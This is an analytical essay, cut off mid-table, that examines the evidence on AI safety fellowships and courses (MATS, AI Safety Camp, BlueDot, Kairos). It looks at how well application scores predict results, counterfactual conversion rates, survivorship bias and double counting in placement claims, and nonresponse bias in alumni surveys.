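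*Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports a similar result for a student group's introductory program. The group interviewed 22 to 40 people for each cohort and admitted about 15, so range restriction may explain the result for the larger pools. It is a weaker explanation for the two spring cohorts, for which the group admitted most applicants.

Combining all the measures improves prediction only a little. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the measures together accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. Each estimate is based on 55 to 67 fellows. With about nine measures and so few fellows, chance alone would account for roughly 15% of the variation in the later two cohorts, so the true predictive power is probably well below the reported figures.

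*Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, a MATS study of a single cohort, found that mentors gave slightly better ratings to people with a referee at an AI safety organization. But knowing about the referee did not improve predictions of those ratings once MATS accounted for its reviewers' scores, which already included one for motivation to work on AI safety.

Publications were somewhat easier to predict. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for whether a fellow later published anything, in four groups of 21 to 87 people. These results are optimistic because MATS built and tested each model on the same fellows. In the two most recent groups, the strongest predictor was a reviewer's score for the applicant's existing publication record. Many fellows who had already published would presumably have published again without MATS.

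The ratings are a crude measure of fellows. Mentors scored them on four qualities, but 60% to 70% of the variation reflected a single overall impression, and the mentors were judging people they had chosen. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, even after MATS moved part of the reviewing to a central team. MATS takes this stability as a sign that a cohort's quality depends more on who applies than on how MATS scores applicants.

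These outcomes do not include entry into the field. A program could be poor at picking the best researchers and still be very good at picking people who were going to work in AI safety anyway. To find out whether it selects such people, MATS would have to compare its application data with the careers of the people it rejected.

### How much is luck?

Chance can decide who gets a place. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes how its author answered questions from 13 mentors and got interviews with three of them, but accepted an offer from another mentor, whose questions they had not had time to answer.

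LawrenceC (2023), in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, argues that applications contain too little information to judge a beginner's potential. In the post, an anonymous senior researcher listed 60 junior people already motivated by AI safety and rated how promising each seemed now and how promising each had seemed at a first meeting. The average rating rose by only 0.05 on a 10-point scale, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37 points, which is large given that most ratings fell between 5 and 8. The two people who now seemed most promising had first struck the researcher as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

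This is one person's informal exercise, and it does not separate errors of judgment from real changes in the people rated. The researcher also had to guess the early ratings afterwards. Hindsight probably pulled those guesses toward the later ratings, so first impressions were probably even less reliable than the figures indicate.

LawrenceC had spoken to a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or a similar program rejected them, even though such judgments are unreliable. In the same post, Beth Barnes, who went on to lead an AI evaluation project, recalls that she probably fell short of the usual coding standard for a machine learning bootcamp. She attended anyway and found that she was not much slower than people with strong reputations as programmers.

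This noise is useful to an evaluator. MATS calls fine distinctions among its top fifth of applicants "largely guesswork". If that is also true near the admission cutoff, the lowest-scoring applicants a program admits should closely resemble those it narrowly rejects. The two groups could still differ in commitment, the trait that matters most here, because mentors may judge it more accurately than research talent. Many rejected MATS applicants also reapply, so some who narrowly miss one cohort will be fellows in the next.

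## How many participants would have entered the field anyway?

Most participants who end up in the field would probably have entered it anyway, judging by the two programs with a published estimate. Between 6% and 8% of participants in both AI Safety Camp and BlueDot's 2022 alignment course seem to have entered the field because of the program, while a larger share entered on a path they had already begun. Neither program is as selective as the leading fellowships. The evidence for MATS is only indirect, and Kairos has made an argument about its alumni without publishing the underlying numbers.

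### AI Safety Camp

Holton and Yagudin published their assessment of AI Safety Camp in January 2024. Their team looked up the careers of 101 people who had attended camps 4 to 6, to avoid depending on the few alumni who answer surveys. They chose these camps because enough time had passed to see what people did next, and because all three were online, which made it more reasonable to group them together.

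Of the 101 people, 67 had written something about AI or AI safety, including forum posts, and 48 had a publication. To find out how many of them owed this to the camp, Holton and Yagudin excluded those whose careers the camp had probably not changed.

They first kept only people who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards. Someone who had published earlier was already a researcher, so a later paper would not indicate a change. Papers from the camp project or follow-on work did not count, because camp teams write up their findings and counting those papers would have made attendance alone look like the start of a research career. This left 21 people, or 20.8%.

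The publication test misses some people whom the camp may well have converted. An AI researcher with several papers who switched to safety because of the camp would fail it, and so would someone who became an engineer or policy adviser at a safety organization and never published. A participant who built a career on their camp project would pass only by also publishing something unrelated, even though such a career is about the best result a camp can have. The test also counts students who would have published their first paper in those years without attending. That paper may not be about safety, and a single paper doesn't show that its author went on to a career in the field.

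Holton and Yagudin then removed from the 21 anyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, since they were likely to publish soon anyway. They were left with eight, or 7.9%, who had "plausibly changed their career trajectory". They considered Fabien Roger, who later worked at the safety organization Redwood Research, typical of the eight.

This step can also err in both directions. It excludes a machine learning student who turned to safety at the camp and would otherwise have spent a career on recommendation algorithms, because they have research experience. It counts a philosophy student who had wanted to work on AI risk for years, as long as they publish and had done no earlier research in the area. The test measures experience, but whether someone would have entered the field anyway depends at least as much on their intentions. Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that the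 camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so even those who seem to have changed course suddenly may not have needed it.

The figure of eight is therefore neither a maximum nor a minimum. Holton trusted it more than the higher figure from a small alumni survey, and estimated a 70% probability that the camp would convert 5% to 10% of its participants if it kept running the same way. But with eight cases out of 101, chance alone gives a 70% interval of about 5% to 11%. Holton's range therefore allows for little beyond the small sample, although misclassifying participants could matter more. A range of perhaps 3% to 15% would be easier to defend.

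The cost estimates are even rougher. Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, which gives $6,000 to $60,000 per converted researcher. In their summary, they quote the middle of that range, $12,000 to $30,000.

Holton had expected virtually all participants to be on their way into AI safety already, and was surprised to find several clear changes of direction. An evaluator who starts out skeptical is less likely to have inflated the result, which is some reassurance given the firm's close ties to the camp. The assessment presents Gavin Leech, one of the firm's directors, as a typical researcher produced by the camp, and the camp's organizers could comment on a draft. The Leech example comes from the survey, not the tracking. The tracking was more exposed to bias at its last step, where someone had to judge who had plausibly changed course. Having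 a second person sort the same 21 people independently would have shown how much the result depended on that judgment.

With a conversion rate of 8%, the other 92% includes both people who would have entered the field anyway and people who never entered it. If we take the 48 people with publications as a rough count of those in the field, about 40 of the 101 got there without needing the camp. That estimate is probably too high for AI safety specifically, since it includes people who published on AI in general.

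No newer assessment seems to have replaced this one, although the camp has grown from 32 participants at camp 4 (excluding project leads) to 130 at camp 9.

### BlueDot's 2022 alignment course

*2022 AI alignment course*, the forum version of BlueDot's analysis, dates from June 2024. Of the 342 people offered places, BlueDot counted 18 working on AI safety at the start and 123 about two years later, and it treated the difference of 105 as newcomers. (Strictly, 105 is the net change. If any of the original 18 had left the field, there would be more newcomers than that.)

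BlueDot Impact sorted the newcomers by the career plans in their application forms. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, because they had other plans or none. The other 85 wanted to work in the field and had tentative ideas about how to enter it, but were not yet contributing. BlueDot compared the 20 people's plans from January 2022 with what they had done since, and read alumni's answers to a January 2024 survey. It concluded that "most of the 20" would not be working in AI safety without the course. Its closing summary counts all 20, but by BlueDot's own reasoning the number should be slightly lower.

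The best feature of this method is that people had written their plans on an application form in advance, so their answers couldn't be influenced by how things turned out. Someone asked years later whether they would have entered the field anyway has to reconstruct what they intended, and may give the course too much credit out of gratitude.

But plans are an imperfect guide to what people would have done. The 20 had no career plans in AI safety, yet they were interested enough to apply for a course on AI alignment. Some of them might have become worried about AI anyway in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

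Some of the 85 would probably have given up without the course, because people often abandon tentative career plans. Applicants also had a reason to exaggerate their commitment, since the form helped decide whether they got in. If the course kept someone in the field who would otherwise have left, it converted them, even though BlueDot classified them as accelerated.

Small changes to these assumptions move the result a lot:

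| Assumption | People converted | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's sorting is right | 20 | 6% |
| A quarter of the 20 would have entered anyway | 15 | 4% |
| A fifth of the 85 would have given up | 37 | 11% |

Errors among the 85 matter more because that group is so large. BlueDot's estimate may therefore be too low, which is unusual for a self-assessment.

The before-and-after comparison gives a much larger estimate. The share of participants working on AI safety rose by 31 percentage points, from 5% to 36%. Treating that whole rise as the program's effect assumes that without the course, the number working on AI safety would have stayed at 18 for two years. If final-year medical students took a weekend first-aid course, the same comparison would show a large rise in the number working as doctors two years later, but nearly all of them would have become doctors anyway. BlueDot's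 participants were less certain to enter their field than medical students are, but 85 of them had already said they wanted to.

If BlueDot sorted everyone correctly, the 18 who started in the field and the 85 who were on their way would have been there anyway, for a total of 103 of the 342. The baseline entry rate is then 30% and the program effect is 6 points, a fifth of the before-and-after increase. About five in six of the people working on AI safety at the end would have got there without the course, although the 85 might have taken longer.

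BlueDot gives the final share as 37% of 342, but 123 out of 342 is 36%. This is a minor error. A more serious problem is that 342 is the number of people who were offered places, and nobody knows how many took the course. BlueDot admits that in 2022 it didn't know who was attending each session or doing the reading. Some facilitators reported attendance on a form, but most of the time people ignored it. Counting everyone with an offer usefully keeps dropouts in the total, but it also means that someone who never turned up and later joined the field could count as one of the 123 "graduates".

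BlueDot argues that its courses have improved greatly since 2022 and expects their impact to be larger. It now tracks attendance, breaks up groups that few people attend, and pays facilitators who each lead five to ten courses. Better teaching could well persuade more people to enter the field, but it isn't evidence of how many would have entered anyway. BlueDot doesn't give such a breakdown for its current headline figure of 25%, so the 2022 analysis remains the best public evidence on its courses.

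### MATS alumni who would have come unpaid

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes an earlier survey in which the share was 35%.

Thomas-Walters thinks the 30% may be the most significant finding in MATS's report, reasoning that people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field without it. This argument has some merit. Very few people with only a passing interest would work for nothing, so the answer is good evidence that MATS attracts committed people.

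Committed people can still struggle to find a job in the field, though. One respondent to the 2024 survey, who had already been through MATS, had been applying for years for any AI safety position that fitted their constraints and was starting to doubt that they would make much difference. Someone equally keen who had never had a mentor, or a reference from one, would presumably have found it even harder to get a job.

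The pay someone would accept also depends on their finances. When Rocket and colleagues asked some alumni why they would have accepted so little, the alumni cited savings, other funding and jobs they could return to, and noted that MATS provides housing, food and an office. Attending unpaid would therefore have meant forgoing income for a couple of months, with most living costs covered. A committed person with rent to pay at home or a family to support might still have had to say no.

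Willingness to come unpaid could even be a sign that the program makes a large difference. An applicant with an equally good offer elsewhere has the least reason to work for nothing, while someone who sees no other way to get a mentor might accept almost any terms. So a person who was certain to enter the field and one who thought MATS was their only chance could give the same answer.

Rocket and colleagues give two further reasons for caution. Alumni answered already knowing how valuable the program had turned out to be, and people for whom the stipend was too low never became alumni. MATS still acted on the answers. It cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which was enough for 85% of the alumni surveyed, and used the savings to admit about 18 more people. The survey was reasonable evidence for setting a stipend but poor evidence of how many fellows would have found jobs anyway.

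MATS's question about publications came closer to a counterfactual. In the 2024 survey, 78% thought their publication would possibly or probably not exist without the program. The 78% combines a weak answer with a stronger one, and it concerns a publication rather than a career. The most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong. A fellow who was certain to enter the field anyway could truthfully say that a particular post would not exist without the program.

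### What MATS scholars would otherwise have done

A better question went to the winter 2023–24 cohort, which had 63 scholars, as MATS then called its fellows. At the start of the program, MATS asked them what they would most likely be doing that winter if it didn't exist. The most common answers were:

- independent alignment research without a mentor (24%);
- a job at a technology company outside alignment (21%);
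- independent alignment research with a mentor (13%);
- taking classes (13%).

Hindsight is less likely to distort these answers than those of alumni, because the scholars had only just started. The retrospective is inconsistent about whether scholars could choose more than one category. If each chose only one, 37% would have been doing independent alignment research that winter. If they could choose several, the share could be as low as 24%. Others would have been in the field by another route. One scholar named the Astra Fellowship, which ran in Berkeley at the same time, and another thought they might have interned at an alignment organization.

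MATS counts alumni who do independent research as working in the field. In the 2024 survey, the 78% of alumni whom MATS reports as working on alignment include the 29% who were doing alignment research independently. The baseline must therefore also include participants who would have done independent research without the program. By that standard, between a quarter and nearly two-fifths of the winter cohort would have been in the field during the program even if they had not attended.

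That doesn't give a baseline for their careers. The research phase lasted only about ten weeks, and a scholar who would have spent them in class or at a software company might have joined the field a year later. Others might have tried research on their own and given up. One MATS alumnus called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said they probably wouldn't be as committed to AI safety without the people they had met. Seven of the eight scholars who would have had a mentor anyway were students, so they might have been able to continue their research for longer. Subtracting the 37% from the 78% would also be wrong, because the two figures describe different cohorts and the baseline would have changed over time.

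A program can make a big difference even to someone who was already in the field. Marius Hobbhahn took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for AI safety work, and was doing safety research on a grant before joining MATS in early 2023. An evaluator would have to count Hobbhahn among those who would have entered anyway. Yet Hobbhahn, who then founded the safety organization Apollo Research, says it would not exist without MATS.

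MATS has newer survey data, but they do not replace these answers. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni how the program had helped them. The most common replies were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The résumé and reference replies are relevant here because both benefits help people get hired for work they may already be able to do. But an alumnus can name any of these benefits whether or not they would have entered the field without MATS.

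### Kairos's argument about its alumni

Kairos makes the boldest claim. Its 2026 funding announcement says that for "a very large fraction" of the roughly 80 past participants it found in full-time AI safety roles, Kairos was the main reason they entered the field. It admits that it can't be sure what they would have done otherwise, but gives three reasons for its belief: its programs reach people early, many of the 80 had dealt with no other AI safety program, and it surveys participants before and after its programs. It gives no figures for any of them.

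If a participant encountered no other program, then no other program deserves credit for their entering the field, which matters because so many people go through several. But it doesn't show that the participant needed Kairos. A student who got into SPAR may have had no reason to apply anywhere else, and might have joined a different program if SPAR had turned them down. Others might have applied for jobs directly.

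It is also common for people to have been through only one program. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Clay found that 78.5% of 647 fellows had done no fellowship besides the one he was studying. If that were enough to show that a fellowship had caused someone's career, nearly every fellowship could claim credit for the careers of about four-fifths of its alumni. The comparison isn't exact, because Kairos presumably means that people had no contact with any other program, which is a stricter test than having done no other fellowship. Clay's figure is also probably too high, since people leave programs off their online profiles. Clay left open what share of fellows would have entered the field anyway, and couldn't think of a way to answer that from his data.

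People also enter the field through routes other than programs. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Unprompted, each listed the four biggest influences on their career. A quarter named a university group, 20% named the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, and 11% named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety. MATS and the Global Challenges Project workshops, which Kairos now runs, got 2% each. Someone whose only program was SPAR could easily have read Yudkowsky and spoken to an 80,000 Hours adviser beforehand.

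The survey's organizers admit that they found some respondents through organizations that bring people into the field, and that respondents may have thought first of projects Coefficient Giving funds, because it was asking the questions. The answers mostly describe influences from 2020 to 2022, when talent programs were fewer and smaller, so the 2% figures should not be applied to today's programs. Kairos now also supports university groups and could claim part of their influence.

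Kairos's focus on people at an early stage is a better argument, because they have probably made fewer plans. But this describes only some of its work. Kairos values the Global Challenges Project workshops for getting people who already know about AI safety to "finally make the pivot into full-time work", and those people may have been close to moving anyway. A university group organizer who knows the programs commented on the announcement that Kairos screens strongly for applicants who care about making AI go well. This may be sensible, but it would tend to raise the share of participants who would have entered the field anyway.

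Like BlueDot's application forms, the surveys before and after each program have the advantage of recording what people intended at the start. But as with any before-and-after comparison, the program may not have caused the change, since someone whose interest was already growing would probably have become more interested during those months anyway.

Events outside the programs may draw more people into the field now than when AI Safety Camp and BlueDot made their estimates. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos reports that many people say recent events, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, triggered their interest. Its most promising participants now start contributing within about five to nine months, compared with one to three years when Kairos was founded. Kairos attributes this mainly to a stronger sense of urgency. If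 news about AI is making people hurry into the field, more of them would probably enter without any particular program. But the larger applicant pool may also include more people who would give up without help, so it isn't clear whether the share who would have entered anyway has risen or fallen.

### Why the estimates can't be averaged

| Program and source | People covered | What was measured | Result | Main weakness |
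|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, Holton and Yagudin, January 2024 | 101 participants in camps 4 to 6 | First publication on AI or AI safety | 8% converted | Sorted people by research experience, not intention |
| BlueDot's 2022 course, BlueDot Impact, June 2024 | 342 people offered places | Roughly full-time work on AI safety | 6% converted; 30% in the field anyway | Relied on stated plans, which people may not have followed |
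| MATS, MATS, 2024 | 72 alumni who answered a survey | Willingness to come without a stipend | 30% | Shows commitment, not access to a job |
| MATS, Rocket and colleagues, winter 2023–24 | Cohort of 63 scholars | Plans for one winter | 24% to 37% would have done independent alignment research | Covers about ten weeks |
| Kairos, Kairos, 2026 | About 80 people with full-time roles | Whether Kairos was the main cause | "A large fraction" | No figures, and weak evidence about what people would otherwise have done |

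Only the results for AI Safety Camp and BlueDot are conversion rates, and the two measure different things. An engineer who joined a safety organization and never published would count as a conversion for BlueDot but not for the camp. A philosophy student with long-standing plans to work on AI risk could count as a conversion for the camp, while BlueDot would classify the same person as accelerated. The similarity between the two rates may be a coincidence.

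Applying either rate to MATS would be a mistake. MATS admits a far smaller share of its applicants and gives participants far more help, so both its baseline and its effect could be much higher than those of an open course. No one has published a conversion rate for any selective full-time fellowship.

BlueDot's 20 conversions are 6% of everyone it accepted but 16% of the 123 people it found working in the field. The 16% is the fairer comparison with Kairos's "large fraction", which covers only people who found jobs. Kairos may have converted a much larger share of its successful alumni than BlueDot did, but it has published much less evidence for its claim.

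## Which alumni go missing when successes are counted?

Alumni who dropped out, left the field or have little online presence are the most likely to go missing. Counting only those who stayed, finished or remained visible causes survivorship bias, which usually makes a placement rate too high. But some missing alumni do work in AI safety, so treating them all as failures makes the rate too low. Tracing everyone would fix the errors caused by missing alumni but would not remove selection bias.

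### The shrinking denominator

Suppose a program admits 100 people and 85 of them finish. Staff can trace 70 of the 85, and 56 of the 70 work in AI safety. The program could report a placement rate of 80% (56 of 70), 66% (56 of 85) or 56% (56 of 100).

The 80% figure is right for the whole group only if the 30 missing people are as likely to work in the field as the 70 whom staff traced. The true rate could be anywhere from 56%, if none of the 30 works in the field, to 86%, if all of them do. If the missing people are half as likely to work in the field as the others, 12 of them do, and the rate is 68%.

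MATS's spring 2024 extension, which gave 36 scholars four more months of research after the main program, has this problem. In a retrospective, MATS reported that 61% of scholars were working full-time on AI safety within five months. But it had followed up only 18 of the 36, so the 61% is 11 people, or 31% of everyone in the extension. If the other 18 were all working full-time on AI safety too, the share would be 81%. MATS gives the sample size, but not beside the headline result.

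The same retrospective gives two versions of the publication rate. Its summary reports that 75% of scholars published something, "of which 57%" had work accepted at a conference, which would be 43% of all scholars. Further down, it reports that 57% of the total cohort had a peer-reviewed paper.

A denominator can also change when staff shorten a claim. In the call for applications to its ninth program, MATS wrote that 80% of alumni "who graduated before 2025" were working on AI safety or security. Leaving out recent graduates was reasonable, because they had hardly had time to find jobs. In the next call, for summer 2026, MATS dropped the restriction and put the share at about 80% of alumni, just after giving a total of 446 fellows. A reader would naturally conclude that about 357 of them worked in the field, which the earlier claim doesn't support.

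The figure has since fallen to 75% of alumni, according to MATS's current home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, which lists 631 participants in total. The drop could mean that MATS now includes recent graduates, that it traced more people or that more alumni have left. MATS doesn't state how many people it traced for any of these three claims.

### Searches that look only for successes

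Kairos got its count of about 80 alumni by having staff check an AI agent's findings by hand. The check removes false successes, such as a stranger with an alum's name or someone whose employer does little safety work, but it can't recover people the agent missed.

Kairos hasn't published the total number of past participants from which the 80 came. The placement rate would be 16% if there were 500 and about 5% if there were 1,500. SPAR has grown fivefold since Kairos took it over, so the total depends heavily on whether it includes the latest rounds.

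Kairos could estimate how many people the agent missed by checking a random sample by hand. If there were 1,000 past participants, the agent would have found 80 and passed over 920. If staff looked up 50 of those 920 at random and two worked in AI safety, that would suggest that about 37 of the 920 do, for a total of 117 and a rate of 12%. With only two cases, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 125, and a larger sample would narrow that range.

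Other programs publish lists of successful alumni without giving a total. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 people working to reduce risks from advanced AI, out of more than 200 fellows. That is less than 14%, which is surely far below ERA's true placement rate, because ERA chose to feature only some of its successful alumni. Such a list helps applicants see where fellows can end up, but evaluators can't calculate a placement rate from it.

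### Who is hard to find?

Clay's dataset of fellowship alumni could include people who had left the field, because Clay collected public profiles and then judged what each person was doing. But *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* covers only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay estimates that these are a third to a half of all alumni.

That could cause a large error. About 80% of the alumni Clay found were working in AI safety. If the alumni it missed were half as likely to be in the field, the overall rate would be 60% with half of all alumni found, and 53% with a third found. If 90% of the missing alumni were in the field, the overall rate would be 85% to 87%.

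Clay produced the 80% figure quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and what Clay calls a subjective judgment of who worked in AI safety. The profiles also include some current participants, who would have raised the rate if Clay counted them as working in the field. Clay was encouraged that the result matched MATS's own figure, but the match is weak confirmation because MATS alumni make up a third of the profiles and MATS's figure may well have the same gaps.

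A commenter noticed that Clay had found 218 MATS profiles, although MATS claimed 446 alumni. The commenter suggested that some alumni had left the field and didn't list MATS because employers elsewhere are less likely to recognize it, and that some senior researchers had removed it from their profiles to avoid unwanted messages. The commenter thought the first explanation was more likely, which seems right because people who still want a job in the field have the most reason to list the fellowship. The 80% figure is therefore probably too high, though nobody knows by how much.

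Some successes are also hard to see. A civil servant who works on AI policy may have a job title that doesn't mention AI, and may be unable to discuss the work online. People at a specialized body such as the UK AI Security Institute are easier to classify. Doctoral students can also be difficult. One respondent to MATS's 2024 alumni survey had gone back to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from the program into a thesis project, but a public profile might show only the same PhD as before.

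Alumni who live on grants can temporarily drop out of a count when they are between grants. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd worries about new researchers with "6-month grant timelines looming over them" and would like them to have longer funding. Suppose 20 of a program's 100 alumni live on six-month grants, with two months between grants. At any time, about five of them will be between grants, and an evaluator who counts only people with current funding will miss them, even if none has left the field.

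Outdated information can cause errors in both directions. ERA's page lists one alumna under the Centre for the Governance of AI, but a longer profile on the same page lists her as working on AI governance at Microsoft. Both jobs would count as AI safety work under most definitions, so the count of successes is unaffected. But if she had moved to an unrelated job, the list would still show her as a success.

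### What counts as working in the field?

A broad definition of placement can raise the placement rate even when staff trace everyone. For example, the 78% in MATS's 2024 report represents roughly 35 people in jobs or internships and 21 doing independent research, out of 72. An intern counts the same as a permanent employee, and an independent researcher with a year's grant counts the same as one living on savings.

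Whether to count independent researchers as successes is debatable. Some do excellent work, and several of the field's organizations grew out of independent research. But anyone who has failed to find a job can call themselves an independent researcher, so a program that counts this group should also report how many of them have funding.

MATS published what it considered representative descriptions of its alumni's work, and they show how hard it is to decide who counts as working in the field. One person was on a project at AI Safety Camp and had just finished an introductory fellowship elsewhere. Another was a postdoctoral researcher on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. MATS doesn't indicate how it classified either. If joining another talent program counts as working in the field, programs can raise their placement rates by admitting one another's alumni, even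 if none of these people ever gets a job.

In the follow-up of the extension, 11 of the 18 people were working full-time on AI safety and four were doing some safety-related work, so the placement rate is 61% or 83% depending on whether part-time work counts. The other three were unemployed five months after the program, and MATS called this a partial failure of its own support for people leaving.

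Rates of rare outcomes are even more sensitive to who is counted. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents to its alumni survey were working on AI capabilities, or making AI more powerful. It later corrected this to 1.4%, or one person in 72, after removing two people who finished the program after the period the report covered and two who answered in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Including the two late respondents would give three people in 74, or 4.1%. MATS argued that this would be misleading because other alumni had also answered late. That is a fair objection to adding only those two, but MATS could have solved the problem by including every late answer.

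### Double counting

When programs share alumni, each program's placement rate can be correct, but adding their placements together counts some people twice. Suppose two programs each spend $500,000 on 50 people, and 30 alumni of each now work in AI safety. If 10 of those alumni attended both programs, the 60 reported placements represent only 50 different people. Each program would report a cost of about $17,000 per placement, but together they spent $20,000 for each person now in the field.

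Real programs overlap in this way. Clay found 13 fellows who had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, and 13 direct links between GovAI's fellowship and ERA. Both figures are probably low, since profiles are often incomplete. Kidd mentions that several PIBBSS fellows and affiliates have also done MATS, and PIBBSS took only 12 fellows in a recent cohort. One of the alumni on MATS's home page, now at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was mentored at both SPAR and MATS, so Kairos and MATS could each count this person as a placement.

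Estimates of program effects can overlap too. Someone might need SPAR to get into MATS, and MATS to get a job. Each program could truthfully claim that this person would not be in the field without it. Each claim is useful to a funder deciding whether to keep that program, but a funder who added up the two effects would count the same person twice.

### Famous alumni

MATS often mentions Apollo Research when it recruits. In MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*, Apollo's founder says the organization needed the program because founders have to know and trust each other, and MATS let them get acquainted and see each other's research before they committed to anything. His account is good evidence that a fellowship can help create an organization, because he was there and explains how the program helped.

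But it is one case, and MATS chose it because it went well. Hobbhahn's cohort had 58 scholars, and MATS's page lists three as notable alumni. The home page has testimonials from 13 people, about 2% of all participants, and people with bad experiences are unlikely to be among them. In the 2024 survey, one alumnus called the program "slightly negative" overall and said it had slowed their involvement in the field. To its credit, MATS published that answer in its report, but someone who read only the testimonials would not see it.

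A few exceptional alumni may matter more than the placement rate. Kairos assumes that a small number of participants will account for much of its impact. If so, a program that produced one Apollo could be worthwhile even if most of its alumni left the field. But rare successes make a program harder to evaluate. Suppose each participant has a 1 in 200 chance of founding an important organization. About three-quarters of cohorts of 58 would then produce no such founder, and the rest would produce at least one by luck. An evaluator who looked only at a successful cohort would estimate a chance several times too high.

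A count of founders across all cohorts is much better evidence. MATS reported that 10% of alumni from before 2025 had co-founded "active" AI safety or security start-ups. This is an actual rate, but it still has survivorship bias because "active" excludes people whose start-ups closed. It also counts founders, not organizations, so a start-up with three MATS founders counts three times.

Other organizations can also claim a famous success. A funder's page, also titled *Marius Hobbhahn*, describes a grant of $30,103 from July 2022, before Hobbhahn joined MATS, and lists the founding of Apollo among its outcomes. The grant and the fellowship may both have been necessary. But if the funder and MATS each used Apollo to justify its whole budget, they would be counting Apollo twice.

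### What a complete follow-up would contain

A complete follow-up table would start with everyone the program admitted and put each person in exactly one category. Here is how it might look for the hypothetical program with 100 people, two years after it ended:

| Situation | People |
|---|---|
| Paid job in AI safety | 30 |
| Internship in AI safety, or another talent program | 6 |
| Independent safety research, with funding | 8 |
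| Independent safety research, without funding | 4 |
| PhD on an AI safety topic | 8 |
| Work on AI capabilities | 3 |
| Other work or study | 8 |
| Looking for work | 3 |
| Finished the program, but staff could not trace them | 15 |
| Did not finish, and staff did not look for them | 15 |
| **Total** | **100** |

Readers could then apply their own definition. Counting only paid jobs gives 30%, adding funded independent research gives 38%, and counting all of the first five rows gives 56%. Reaching 80% requires leaving the 30 people in the last two rows out of the total, and readers could see that choice from the table.

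The program should count every cohort at the same interval after it ends, so that older cohorts don't look better just because their members have had longer to find jobs. It should record where it found each person's job and when it last checked. A second person should independently classify a sample of alumni. Staff should also look up people who dropped out, since some may have left early to take a job in the field. The table should also list which other programs each person attended and whether they already worked in AI safety when they started.

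No program can easily find all the people whom other programs also count. Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a database for sharing information about participants and job applicants among several organizations, and hopes it could also track programs' impact. If it worked, it could identify people who are counted more than once. But participants will be able to opt out, and those who have left AI safety have little reason to stay in a database meant to help people find jobs there. Programs would therefore still need to keep an anonymous count of everyone they admitted, including those who opted out.

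## How much can low survey response inflate the results?

Low response can inflate a result severely, but a low rate doesn't prove that it has. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, which fewer than half of alumni answered, 78% of respondents were doing alignment work. The share among all alumni could be from 36% to 90%, depending on what the nonrespondents were doing, though an overstatement of up to 15 percentage points is much more plausible than one of 40. Alumni's answers about what they would have done without a program are harder to trust than placement rates, because researchers can't check them against public records.

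### The formula

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Let r be the response rate, R the average among respondents and N the average among everyone else. The true average weights each group by its size:

true average = r × R + (1 − r) × N

An evaluator who has only the survey reports R. The bias is R minus the true average:

bias = R − r × R − (1 − r) × N = (1 − r) × (R − N)

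The bias in a surveyed placement rate equals the nonresponse rate multiplied by the difference in placement rate between respondents and non-respondents. Suppose 80% of respondents work in AI safety but only 60% of non-respondents do. The survey then overstates the placement rate by 2 percentage points if 90% of alumni reply, 10 points if 50% reply, and 18 points if 10% reply. If both groups have the same placement rate, there is no bias at any response rate.

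The program knows r and R but not N. When the outcome is a share of people, N must be between 0% and 100%, so the true share lies within a range exactly as wide as the nonresponse rate. A higher response rate narrows that range even if nobody learns how large the bias was.

### Who answers an alumni survey?

People with good news have an obvious reason to reply, and so do people who are grateful to the program or still feel part of its community. US research on volunteering offers a close parallel. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) reports that people who volunteer answer surveys at higher rates than people who don't. Surveys with low response therefore tend to overestimate how many people volunteer. Alumni who fill in a form for a fellowship they attended two years ago are also volunteering in a small way, and those most willing to do it may well be the most committed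 to the field.

Success can also make people less likely to reply. Someone leading a research team has less time for a long questionnaire than someone between jobs, and surveys of organizational leaders typically get replies from only about a third of them. Some busy people do reply, such as Apollo Research's founder, who said in the 2024 survey that the organization would not exist without MATS.

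Alumni who are struggling to find work may respond to a survey partly to get help. When MATS asked what support would be useful, 39% of respondents wanted job recommendations and 46% wanted introductions to research collaborators. If some of them replied for this reason, the survey would overrepresent people still looking for work.

These tendencies bias the results in opposite directions. The first is probably stronger for most programs, though this is a judgment about motives rather than a measurement. MATS relies on the same judgment when it advises treating its 2025 survey as an upper bound on its impact. The survey would underestimate that impact if the most successful alumni were too busy to reply.

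### What MATS's 2024 survey can support

The 72 respondents were 46% of alumni from the first four programs, which implies about 157 alumni in total. About 56 of the 72 were doing alignment work, whether in a job, in an internship, or independently. The survey has no data on the other 85 alumni. The true share doing alignment work would be 36% (56 of 157) if none of those 85 were doing it and 90% (141 of 157) if all of them were.

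The overall share must fall within these limits if the answers are accurate, but the extremes are hard to believe. The table shows what the overall share would be under several assumptions about the 85, and how often each kind of alum must have replied to produce the survey's results.

| Non-respondents doing alignment work | All alumni doing alignment work | Reply rate of those doing it | Reply rate of the others |
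|---|---|---|---|
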